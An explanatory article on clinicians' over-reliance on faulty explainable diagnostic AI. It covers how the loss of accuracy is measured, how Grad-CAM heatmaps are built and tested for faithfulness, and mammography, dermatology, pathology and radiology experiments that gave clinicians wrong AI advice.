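# Over-reliance on faulty explainable AI in medical diagnosis

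## Explainable diagnostic tools and how a fall in accuracy is measured

Explainable diagnostic AI is software that suggests a diagnosis and gives the clinician some information about why it did so. For example, a radiologist working without the tool might correctly see no pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The tool then suggests pneumonia and highlights the base of the left lung in red. The radiologist looks again at that spot, where a rib crosses a blood vessel, thinks it looks a little whiter than before, and changes the report. The patient goes home with antibiotics for an infection they do not have.

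Experiments can measure how often this happens, to which clinicians, and whether the red patch makes it more or less likely. The size of the measured effect depends a good deal on which conditions the experimenter compares.

The red patch is a heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the model's output. Other tools show similar cases, which are earlier images with a settled diagnosis that the model treats as close to the new one, so that the clinician can compare them. A written explanation is a rationale in ordinary language, usually from a language model, and reads much like a colleague's note. Some tools cite sources instead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built one for questions about skin disease. It searches a store of guidelines, textbooks and case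 reports and shows the sources beside its answer.

Developers offer explanations partly as a safeguard. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, that explanations are meant to let clinicians check the system's reasoning and catch its errors. In the invented case, the radiologist's check made things worse.

### Automation bias

The radiologist's change of mind is an example of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues trace the phrase to work by Mosier and colleagues on pilots in simulated flight (*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, 2009). In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that this bias can produce. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated prompt, either without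 checking it against other information or despite what that information shows. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

The invented pneumonia is a commission error. An omission error would occur if a tool that marks suspicious spots on mammograms missed a small cancer, and a reader who would have found it without the tool missed it too. A tool that marks nothing often has nothing to explain, so explanations probably have more influence, good or bad, on commission errors than on omission errors.

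Most early research concerned aviation and process control, the running of industrial plants. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) studied the same two errors in prescribing software, where a doctor can miss a dangerous drug because no alert appeared, or leave out a safe one because of a false alert. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists medical diagnostics among the AI settings with evidence of automation bias. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

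Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, whatever the user's reason for doing so. Alberdi and colleagues think the word encourages people to conclude wrongly that the user was complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, does link complacency to situations where people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. But in the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, the tool could have harmful effects even when readers reported mistrusting it. They also describe how a reader could miss a cancer without trusting the tool at all, because checking many false marks leaves less time and attention for the rest of the image.

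### Three comparisons

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. The AI is right on 80 scans and wrong on 20.

| | Scans | Right unaided | Right with AI | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 60 (75%) | 68 (85%) | +10 points |
| AI wrong | 20 | 10 (50%) | 6 (30%) | −20 points |
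| All scans | 100 | 70 (70%) | 74 (74%) | +4 points |

Wrong advice lowered this radiologist's accuracy by 20 points. In an experiment, wrong advice means any AI output that contradicts the established diagnosis. The figure is the difference between accuracy with wrong advice and the unaided baseline, which is the accuracy of the same or comparable users on comparable cases with no AI. Only this comparison can show that a tool made people less accurate than they would be without it. Lyell and colleagues had each of 120 medical students prescribe with correct alerts, with incorrect alerts and with no alerts, and used the scenarios without alerts as the control.

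Other studies compare accuracy with wrong advice to accuracy with correct advice. In the table, that is 30% against 85%, a gap of 55 points. Only 20 of those points are the fall from unaided accuracy caused by wrong advice. Another 25 arise because the scans the AI got wrong were also harder for the radiologist, and 10 are the help the AI gave on the scans it got right. Researchers can remove the difference in difficulty by writing a right and a wrong AI answer for the same case and giving each to different people, but the gap will still include the help from right answers. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of roughly this kind, in which one group of physicians saw a language model's unmodified suggestions and another saw suggestions with errors planted in three of six written cases. A gap between two such groups shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether the physicians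 would have done better with no advice.

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers give some users wrong advice with an explanation and others the same wrong advice without one. This is the right test of whether a heatmap makes users more likely to accept a mistake or to notice it, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be without AI. If a heatmap raised the radiologist's accuracy on the 20 bad scans from 30% to 40%, it would have helped, but the radiologist would still be 10 points less accurate than without AI. Answering both questions requires three conditions: no AI, wrong advice alone, and wrong advice with its explanation.

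### Adoption and resistance

Accuracy figures do not show who changed their mind. Researchers often report how often people followed correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, but Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person who "followed" correct advice may simply have agreed with it already. They propose collecting one answer before the advice appears and another afterwards, then calculating both rates only from cases where the first answer differed from the AI's.

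Adoption rate = (cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right, and the user switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right)

Resistance rate = (cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong, and the user kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong)

Schemmer and colleagues call these fractions relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Their theoretical goal is 100% on both, which a user would reach by always knowing when to follow the AI's advice. Both fractions also appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) and in the skin-disease study by Chanda and colleagues.

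In the invented example, the radiologist was initially wrong and the AI right on 20 scans. The radiologist switched to the AI's answer on 8 of them, so the adoption rate is 8/20, or 40%. On another 10 scans, the radiologist was initially right and the AI wrong. The radiologist kept the right answer on 6 of these, so the resistance rate is 6/10, or 60%, and over-relied on the AI by switching to its wrong answer on the other 4. On the remaining 70 scans, the two agreed from the start (both right on 60, both wrong on 10), so those scans count towards neither rate.

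Both the adoption rate and the resistance rate are needed to describe what happened, because average accuracy can reward complete deference. A radiologist who copied the AI every time would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and would get 80 scans right, six more than the radiologist who thought about the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an explanation may raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

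Deferring to an AI is sometimes reasonable, however. Schemmer and colleagues grant that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the current definition of appropriate reliance lacks formal statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. Its alternative separates how often a person follows the AI from how well that person can tell one situation from another. A low resistance rate therefore means that users gave up many right answers, but it does not establish that they were careless.

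The resistance rate is calculated only from cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong, which are rare when both are usually right. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians, and only 48 were of this kind. A resistance rate from a small study may therefore be inaccurate.

Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. They also found that 20 relied on novices, so most of what researchers know about these measures comes from non-experts. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and that people who commit to a first guess may cling to it. If so, the two-step procedure would make users look more resistant to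 the AI's advice than they are at work. It must also miss some omission errors, because users search the whole image before the AI's marks, or the lack of them, can discourage them from doing so.

### The break-even point

Whether a tool with these effects does good or harm overall depends on how often it is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, as a fraction of cases. Let g be the gain in the user's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and l the loss on cases where it is wrong, both against the unaided baseline. The gain applies to a share a of the cases and the loss to the other 1 − a, so the change in overall accuracy is

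a·g − (1 − a)·l

This is above zero when a·g is larger than (1 − a)·l. Moving the terms in a to one side gives a·(g + l) > l, and so the tool helps only if

a > l / (g + l)

The hypothetical radiologist has g = 10 and l = 20, so the break-even accuracy is 20/30, or two-thirds. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the net gain is 8 − 4 = 4 points, as shown in the table. If it is right 60% of the time, the result is 6 − 8 = −2 points, and the radiologist would do better without the tool.

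The gain g and the loss l can be calculated using the adoption and resistance rates. The gain is the adoption rate multiplied by the share of AI-right cases that the user first got wrong, which here is 40% of 25%, or 10 points. The loss is the share of right answers that the user gave up, multiplied by the share of AI-wrong cases that the user first got right, which here is 40% of 50%, or 20 points. At the same rates, a better clinician therefore gains less and loses more from the AI. Suppose an expert has these rates but, unaided, gets 90% of the AI-right scans and 80% of the AI-wrong scans right. Then g is 4, l is 32, and the AI must be right on about 89% of scans before it helps. A real expert would perhaps resist wrong advice more often, which would lower that threshold.

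Above the break-even point, a tool can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on every case the AI gets wrong. For example, ten radiologists might read the 100 scans, with the number of correct readings falling from five to three on each of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. Those 20 patients would all have had a better chance of a correct reading without the AI, but average accuracy would still rise by four points. Skitka found the same pattern in a flight simulation with 80 students. Those with an automated aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without (88.67 against 83.68 on average), but missed more of the six events that the aid failed to announce (2.44 against 0.18).

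Overall accuracy in an experiment with planted errors is a poor guide to practice because the researchers choose the value of a. Sánchez notes that one mammography experiment made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. At that rate the invented tool would add one point to average accuracy, compared with eight and a half if it were right 95% of the time. The separate figures for g and l should apply better to clinical practice, but not perfectly, because users adjust to the tool they have. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on weaker AI, so the loss on each wrong case may grow as wrong cases become rarer.

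Finally, the calculation gives every error the same weight. Chanda and colleagues consider an error more dangerous when a physician abandons a correct answer for a wrong one, and a hospital might well agree. If losing one correct answer counts as much as correcting three wrong ones, the hypothetical tool scores 8 − 12, a net loss of four points, and the accuracy it needs to break even rises from two-thirds to about 86%.

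## Why an explanation might expose an error or hide it

An explanation could reduce or increase the loss of diagnostic accuracy that wrong AI advice causes. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms, and several may operate at once. They lead to different predictions about wrong advice, so researchers can partly tell them apart through experiments.

### Verification

According to the verification account, an explanation helps when it makes checking the AI's answer easier than working it out. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, assume that people weigh effort against reward when they choose between accepting the AI's answer, which takes no effort, and solving the problem or checking the answer themselves. Many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues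 suspect that reading the explanation in those experiments took about as much work as the task itself.

Five experiments tested the idea on 731 online workers, using mazes with a start and four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. In some conditions the AI also drew its route on the maze as a coloured line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

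In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's answer and half also saw the line. People who didn't see the line accepted wrong exits more often in medium mazes than in small ones. The line made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, but it clearly reduced over-reliance in large ones. The published estimates appear to be differences in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a large maze were about 5.7 times as high without the line as with it (95% credible interval 2.4 to 16).

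In the second experiment, 170 new people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"). The directions held the same information as the line, but readers had to trace each step on the maze. Over-reliance was higher than with the line in both medium and large mazes, and no different from over-reliance with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, 15 people saw a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the errors harder to overlook. None of them accepted a wrong exit.

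In the fourth experiment, with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between working without an explanation for 100 credits and working with one for fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits for the line than for the written directions.

These experiments are a good test of whether an explanation can ever reduce over-reliance, but they do not show whether participants would have done better with no AI. An earlier attempt by the same team, using questions about Wikipedia passages, found no large effect and ended early. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the passages were so easy to skim that highlighting the answer saved no effort. That fits their account, though one could explain almost any null result this way afterwards.

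*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a stronger claim, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed checking in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team outperformed both in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so without the explanation, when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits their claim, but they sorted the explanations themselves when the results were already known. The table includes only one clinical task, treating sepsis, and the team did not outperform both the person and the AI on it.

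A diagnosis is usually much harder to check than a maze. Anyone can see at a glance that a line crosses a wall, but a radiologist shown a red patch at the base of a lung still has to decide whether the whiteness there is infection, which is the original task on a smaller area. Fok and Weld count medical applications among the tasks where explanations generally do not allow verification. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that highlights on ordinary images give only partial information about a model's behaviour, whereas the line in their maze study showed the whole route. Some diagnoses also cannot be made from the image alone. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, left pneumonia out of their comparison because it is a clinical diagnosis, not a radiological one.

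The resemblance is closer for findings that are hard to spot but obvious once pointed out, such as a hairline fracture. A reader who sees normal bone at the marked spot can reject the AI's answer. But if the AI wrongly reports no fracture, it has nothing to mark, and the reader must search the whole image. Even in the maze, as Fok and Weld note, a bad route to an exit does not prove that no good route exists, so a user who catches the error still has to solve the problem from scratch.

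When advice is wrong, the verification account predicts that an explanation will reduce over-reliance if it makes the error easy to see, especially on hard cases with something at stake. Otherwise it predicts no change. In a thesis with experiments on lay users, Zhang found the most over-reliance on difficult decisions, but common explanations showing which features mattered did not effectively reduce it. This fits the account if such explanations make checking no easier. The account cannot readily explain why an explanation would make over-reliance worse.

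### Persuasion

People may treat an explanation as a sign that its source knows the answer. This is often reasonable when a busy doctor is listening to a colleague, because someone who can describe the position and texture of a shadow has usually looked at it carefully. But a language model can produce equally fluent detail for a wrong diagnosis, so its detail is not a good guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

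*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to the step-by-step reasoning that many language models display. Such text resembles human deliberation, so users come to see the system as capable of judgement. That alone does not make them defer to it, just as they would not trust every person to calculate a dose. They defer if they also believe that the system knows more than they do. Its answer may then replace their own weighing of the evidence, when it should only add to it.

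An explanation can persuade people even when its reasons are poor. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. They also cite a classic study in which people asked to use a photocopier. Others agreed more often when the request included a redundant reason, that the person had to make copies. Fok and Weld add that confirmation bias can play a part. Reasons that match a user's hunch strengthen it, and the user may explain away reasons that don't match because it is convenient.

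If explanations mainly persuade, they should make people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong, so the adoption rate would rise and the resistance rate would fall. The effect should be greatest when explanations are fluent and detailed, and when users think the AI is the better diagnostician.

 

The direct evidence is thin, however. Lack and colleagues offer an argument without experimental evidence, and people who say they trust a system may still reject its wrong diagnosis. In the maze tasks, written directions did not increase over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as a sign that hard-to-use explanations do not act as an extra signal for trust. But those directions were just a list of turns, and a paragraph of fluent medical prose might have more effect.

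### Attention

A heatmap also directs the reader's attention, whether or not the reader trusts it. A red patch on a grey image attracts the eye. If it lies over a harmless region, the reader spends time there and has less for the rest of the image, including the lesion. Mammogram readers can similarly lose time to false marks without believing them.

If this account is right, the harm depends on where the patch lies. A misplaced patch should lead doctors to miss lesions outside it and report false findings inside it, and this could happen even when the AI's diagnosis is right. A well-placed patch should help. A written explanation should have a similar effect only if it names a location.

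Heatmaps often point to the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on chest X-rays, using images where the model had correctly detected the abnormality. Grad-CAM was the best method overall, but its hit rate (the share of images where the hottest point fell inside the abnormality) was 29.4% worse than the radiologists' when averaged over ten findings, and 65.9% worse for lung lesions. The gap in localisation was largest for small, multiple or irregularly shaped abnormalities. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) found a similar gap, with Grad-CAM's hottest point hitting at most 57.5% of findings, against 88.8% for radiologists.

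Heatmaps can still resemble the way radiologists look at an image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists and found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. A heatmap that highlights a region the reader would inspect anyway probably diverts little attention. These three studies show that heatmaps often highlight the wrong region, but none tested how a heatmap changes a reader's diagnosis, so they don't show whether readers follow them.

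### Anchoring

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to end up close to it. A radiologist who first sees "pneumonia" on the screen starts from that diagnosis and may not adjust far enough away from it. The explanation may matter little compared with seeing the answer first. However, Fok and Weld note that explanations can also cause anchoring if users see them before forming a view.

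The prediction is that wrong advice sways users with or without an explanation, and that the timing of the answer matters more than what accompanies it. A reader who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer should be harder to sway. Several of the remedies that change the reading order are based on this idea.

Anchoring cannot fully explain the over-reliance in the mazes. Participants saw the AI's chosen exit alongside the maze in every condition, yet they over-relied less when offered a larger bonus and not at all when the faulty part of the line turned blue. But Vasconcelos and colleagues did not vary when the answer appeared, so anchoring may explain some of the remaining over-reliance.

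### How Grad-CAM builds a heatmap

How much a heatmap helps a user check an answer depends on what goes into it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a heatmap method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern is present in each part of the image. The network uses these maps to compute a score for each class, such as pneumonia.

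Grad-CAM first calculates the gradient of the class score, which is how much the score would change if the number in a given cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight for that map:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and applies a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

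heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the score for the class being explained. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network has two feature maps. One responds to hazy white patches and has a weight of 2 for pneumonia, and the other responds to clear lung and has a weight of −1. At the base of the left lung the values are 0.9 and 0.1, so the heatmap value is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, and the region turns red. Near the top of the lung the values are 0.1 and 0.8, so the sum is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The ReLU changes this to zero, and the region stays grey.

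This calculation does not take into account whether the patient has pneumonia. If a rib crossing a blood vessel produces a haze value of 0.9, the heatmap value is 1.7, the same as if an infection had produced that haze. The map therefore shows which regions raised the score, but not whether those regions contain signs of pneumonia.

For one common kind of network, the link between map and score is exact. If the network averages each feature map over the image and takes a weighted sum, then

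class score = constant + average over all cells of Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

where wₖ is the network's own weight for feature map k, and αₖ is proportional to it. The sum inside the average is the heatmap before the ReLU, apart from scale. As Chapagai and colleagues point out, such a map only rearranges the evidence in the score and is no independent check on it. A confident mistake therefore comes with strong evidence somewhere on the map.

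They also tested whether heatmaps reveal mistakes in practice. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions by each network on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how concentrated the heat was on the chest, rather than spread evenly over the image. For the convolutional network, they scored how well this measure separated correct positive findings from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better in all three places, scoring 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

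Measuring how concentrated the heat is on the chest can reveal heat on a shoulder or a corner label, but not on the wrong part of a lung. A radiologist might notice more. The maps are also coarse. This network's grid was 10 × 10, so each cell spanned a tenth of the image's width, far more than many nodules. The edges look smooth on screen because the grid is stretched to fit the image.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

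An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computed, and plausible if it fits what a knowledgeable reader would expect. Suppose a network has learned to diagnose pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A faithful heatmap would highlight the label, which would look implausible and expose the problem. An unfaithful heatmap that highlighted the lungs would look plausible and hide it.

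The rib in the earlier example is a harder problem, because a faithful heatmap also looks plausible there. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong" and think they are one reason explanations seldom reveal errors. They also argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check the answer. A justification that played no part in the model's calculation could still point to a real fracture. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, are more sceptical of explanations produced after the fact. They argue that a perfectly faithful one would amount to the model itself, and would rather have experts test the system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

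Researchers can easily confuse plausibility with faithfulness when they measure them. Overlap with a radiologist's outline or gaze is evidence of plausibility. A heatmap may score badly on this overlap because the method misrepresents the model, or because the model used the wrong region, which a faithful map should show. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell which.

A more direct test of faithfulness reveals the image piece by piece, starting with the regions the heatmap ranks highest, and tracks the model's score. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports such a test on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random mask, although its heatmaps looked more focused than those of the method that scored best. The study advises caution with this measure because it disagreed with both how the heatmaps looked and a related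 measure. The disagreement at least shows that a focused appearance doesn't guarantee a faithful heatmap.

### Sanity checks for heatmaps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known tests of faithfulness, which set two minimum requirements. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, and also when they train the network on randomly shuffled labels. If a method gave the same heatmaps for a network trained on CT scans with their real diagnoses and one trained on the same scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

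Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by making a network's weights random. Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps hardly changed. The researchers also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some heatmaps. Outlines of the object in an image look like an explanation even if the network didn't use them.

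In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used the weight test and three others to assess eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays. The other three tests measured whether heatmaps located the abnormality, and whether they stayed similar when the team retrained the same network or used a different one. All eight methods failed at least one test. Grad-CAM passed the weight test but located pneumothorax, air around the lung, no better than a single average mask laid over every image. XRAI located abnormalities best but failed the weight test. Guided Backprop passed the weight test this time, under a different pass mark, so whether a method passes depends partly on how researchers run the test.

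The weight-randomisation check can rule out a heatmap that has nothing to do with the model, but it cannot show that a faithful one will help a clinician catch a mistake. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the weights, their heatmaps changed as they should, but the heatmaps did not reliably separate right findings from wrong ones.

### Predictions for wrong advice

Researchers can test verification against persuasion by comparing wrong advice with and without an explanation. Verification predicts that the explanation will reduce over-reliance or leave it unchanged, while persuasion predicts an increase. The effect of attention is harder to isolate. If a bad heatmap lowers accuracy, it may have convinced readers or only distracted them, and researchers would have to move the highlighted area or track readers' eyes to find out. To test anchoring, they would have to change when the answer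 appears.

| Account | Effect of adding an explanation to wrong advice | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Less over-reliance if the error is easy to see, otherwise no change | Hard cases with a quick check |
| Persuasion | More over-reliance | Fluent, detailed reasons from an AI that the user thinks knows more |
| Attention | More missed lesions outside the patch and more false findings inside it | Small lesions away from the patch |
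| Anchoring | Little change, because the answer itself does the harm | The user sees the answer before forming a view |

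## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

How much an explanation could help or hurt depends partly on how much wrong advice lowers accuracy without one. Published estimates for clinicians range from almost no change to a gap of 60 percentage points. The largest estimates come from experiments that compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they don't show how far accuracy falls below that of unaided clinicians.

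### Missed cancers in mammography

The oldest evidence concerns computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and leaves the diagnosis to the reader. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues tested how incorrect marking affects readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises the study as showing that incorrect marking made readers miss cancers they had read correctly without the software.

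In 2013 Povyakalo and colleagues found that the effect of such software depended on the reader's skill. It raised sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader finds, by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from normal tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. A plausible reason is that strong readers outperform others mainly on subtle cancers, which the software is also likely to leave unmarked. Weaker readers would have missed those cancers anyway. However, six readers is a small sample, and if the researchers picked them by their unaided scores, some of the fall could be regression to the mean.

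A recent experiment with a commercial AI tool found a larger loss. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, recruited ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something on 14 normal mammograms. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026).

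False marks had the opposite effect. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI had marked, specificity (the share that readers correctly called normal) rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. On one of these mammograms, six of the ten readers marked a false finding without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI had scored the suspicious regions on that mammogram at 35% or less, and such low scores may have reassured readers.

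The 32-point fall in sensitivity is one of the clearest estimates of the harm done when an AI fails to flag cancers, but every reader read the set without AI first and with it second. The readers would also have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms if they had simply become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. A comparison group that read the set twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from this reluctance.

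### Planted errors in dermatology

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced errors into a neural network's output. The network displayed a probability for each of seven skin lesion diagnoses. Raters first diagnosed every image without the network's help, then saw the probabilities and could change their answer. With the network's normal output, the accuracy of 302 raters rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

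In a further test with 155 raters, the researchers made some of the output faulty. Where the network favoured the correct diagnosis, they swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with normal output and fell by a median of 6.3% with faulty output. Raters at every level of experience were susceptible, from those with less than a year of practice in examining lesions under magnification to those with more than ten.

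The 6.3% is a fall below unaided accuracy, because each rater's own first answer served as the baseline. It is much smaller than the fall in mammography, for several possible reasons. The raters had just committed to a diagnosis, which may have made them harder to sway. They also had fewer correct first answers than an expert would have on an easier task, so there were fewer to change to wrong ones. And a diagnosis drawn at random from the other six often won't fit the lesion's appearance, which may have made the wrong advice easier to reject.

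### Real errors in pathology

In two pathology studies, the wrong advice came from working AI models. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to sort 115 slides of larynx biopsies into normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (precancerous change) and invasive cancer. Each pathologist read all the slides with and without the AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI gave a confidence score and a heatmap with its diagnosis.

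The pathologists missed the cancer in 35 of 312 assisted readings of slides that contained it. The model was also wrong in 19 of those 35 misses, all on the same six slides. Some of these slides showed crushed tissue or awkwardly angled cuts, and one had a cancer beneath a normal surface. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI.

The AI still prevented more misses than it caused. With it, sensitivity for cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, and missed readings fell from about 54 to about 35. Some of the five lost diagnoses might also have been missed without AI, because a pathologist who reads a difficult slide twice does not always reach the same answer.

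Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

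Experts followed the AI from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), and from the wrong side to the correct side in 29. By this measure, switching towards the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. As with the biopsies, some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any AI.

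The 7% is low partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The resistance rate excludes those, so it would show more over-reliance. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases. That figure appears to count only cases with wrong advice, so it may differ from the 7% as much because of how it was calculated as because the radiologists behaved differently.

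### Wrong advice against correct advice

Several well-known experiments did not measure how clinicians performed without advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

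Radiologists did 40.10% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 37.53% better. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from the effect of inaccurate advice.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong, as 27.54% of the radiologists and 41.73% of the other physicians did. Another 28.26% of the radiologists and 17.32% of the others rejected all the wrong advice they received. The label "susceptible" is too strong without a baseline, because a physician who would get each of two X-rays wrong half the time with no advice would get both wrong about a quarter of the time.

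The most quoted figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the radiologists first read a training set of ten mammograms, all with correct AI suggestions, and then a set of 40. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of those 40. Roy and colleagues report that inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

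These gaps of 60 and 37 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, though they are often taken to measure the harm alone. Suppose the inexperienced readers would have got 50% right without the AI. Wrong suggestions then lowered their score by 30 points, and correct suggestions raised it by 30. If they would have got 75% right, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 55 points and correct ones raised it by only 5. The first case may be closer to the truth, since Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that these readers rated their own skill at a median of two out of ten, and the AI's accuracy at nine.

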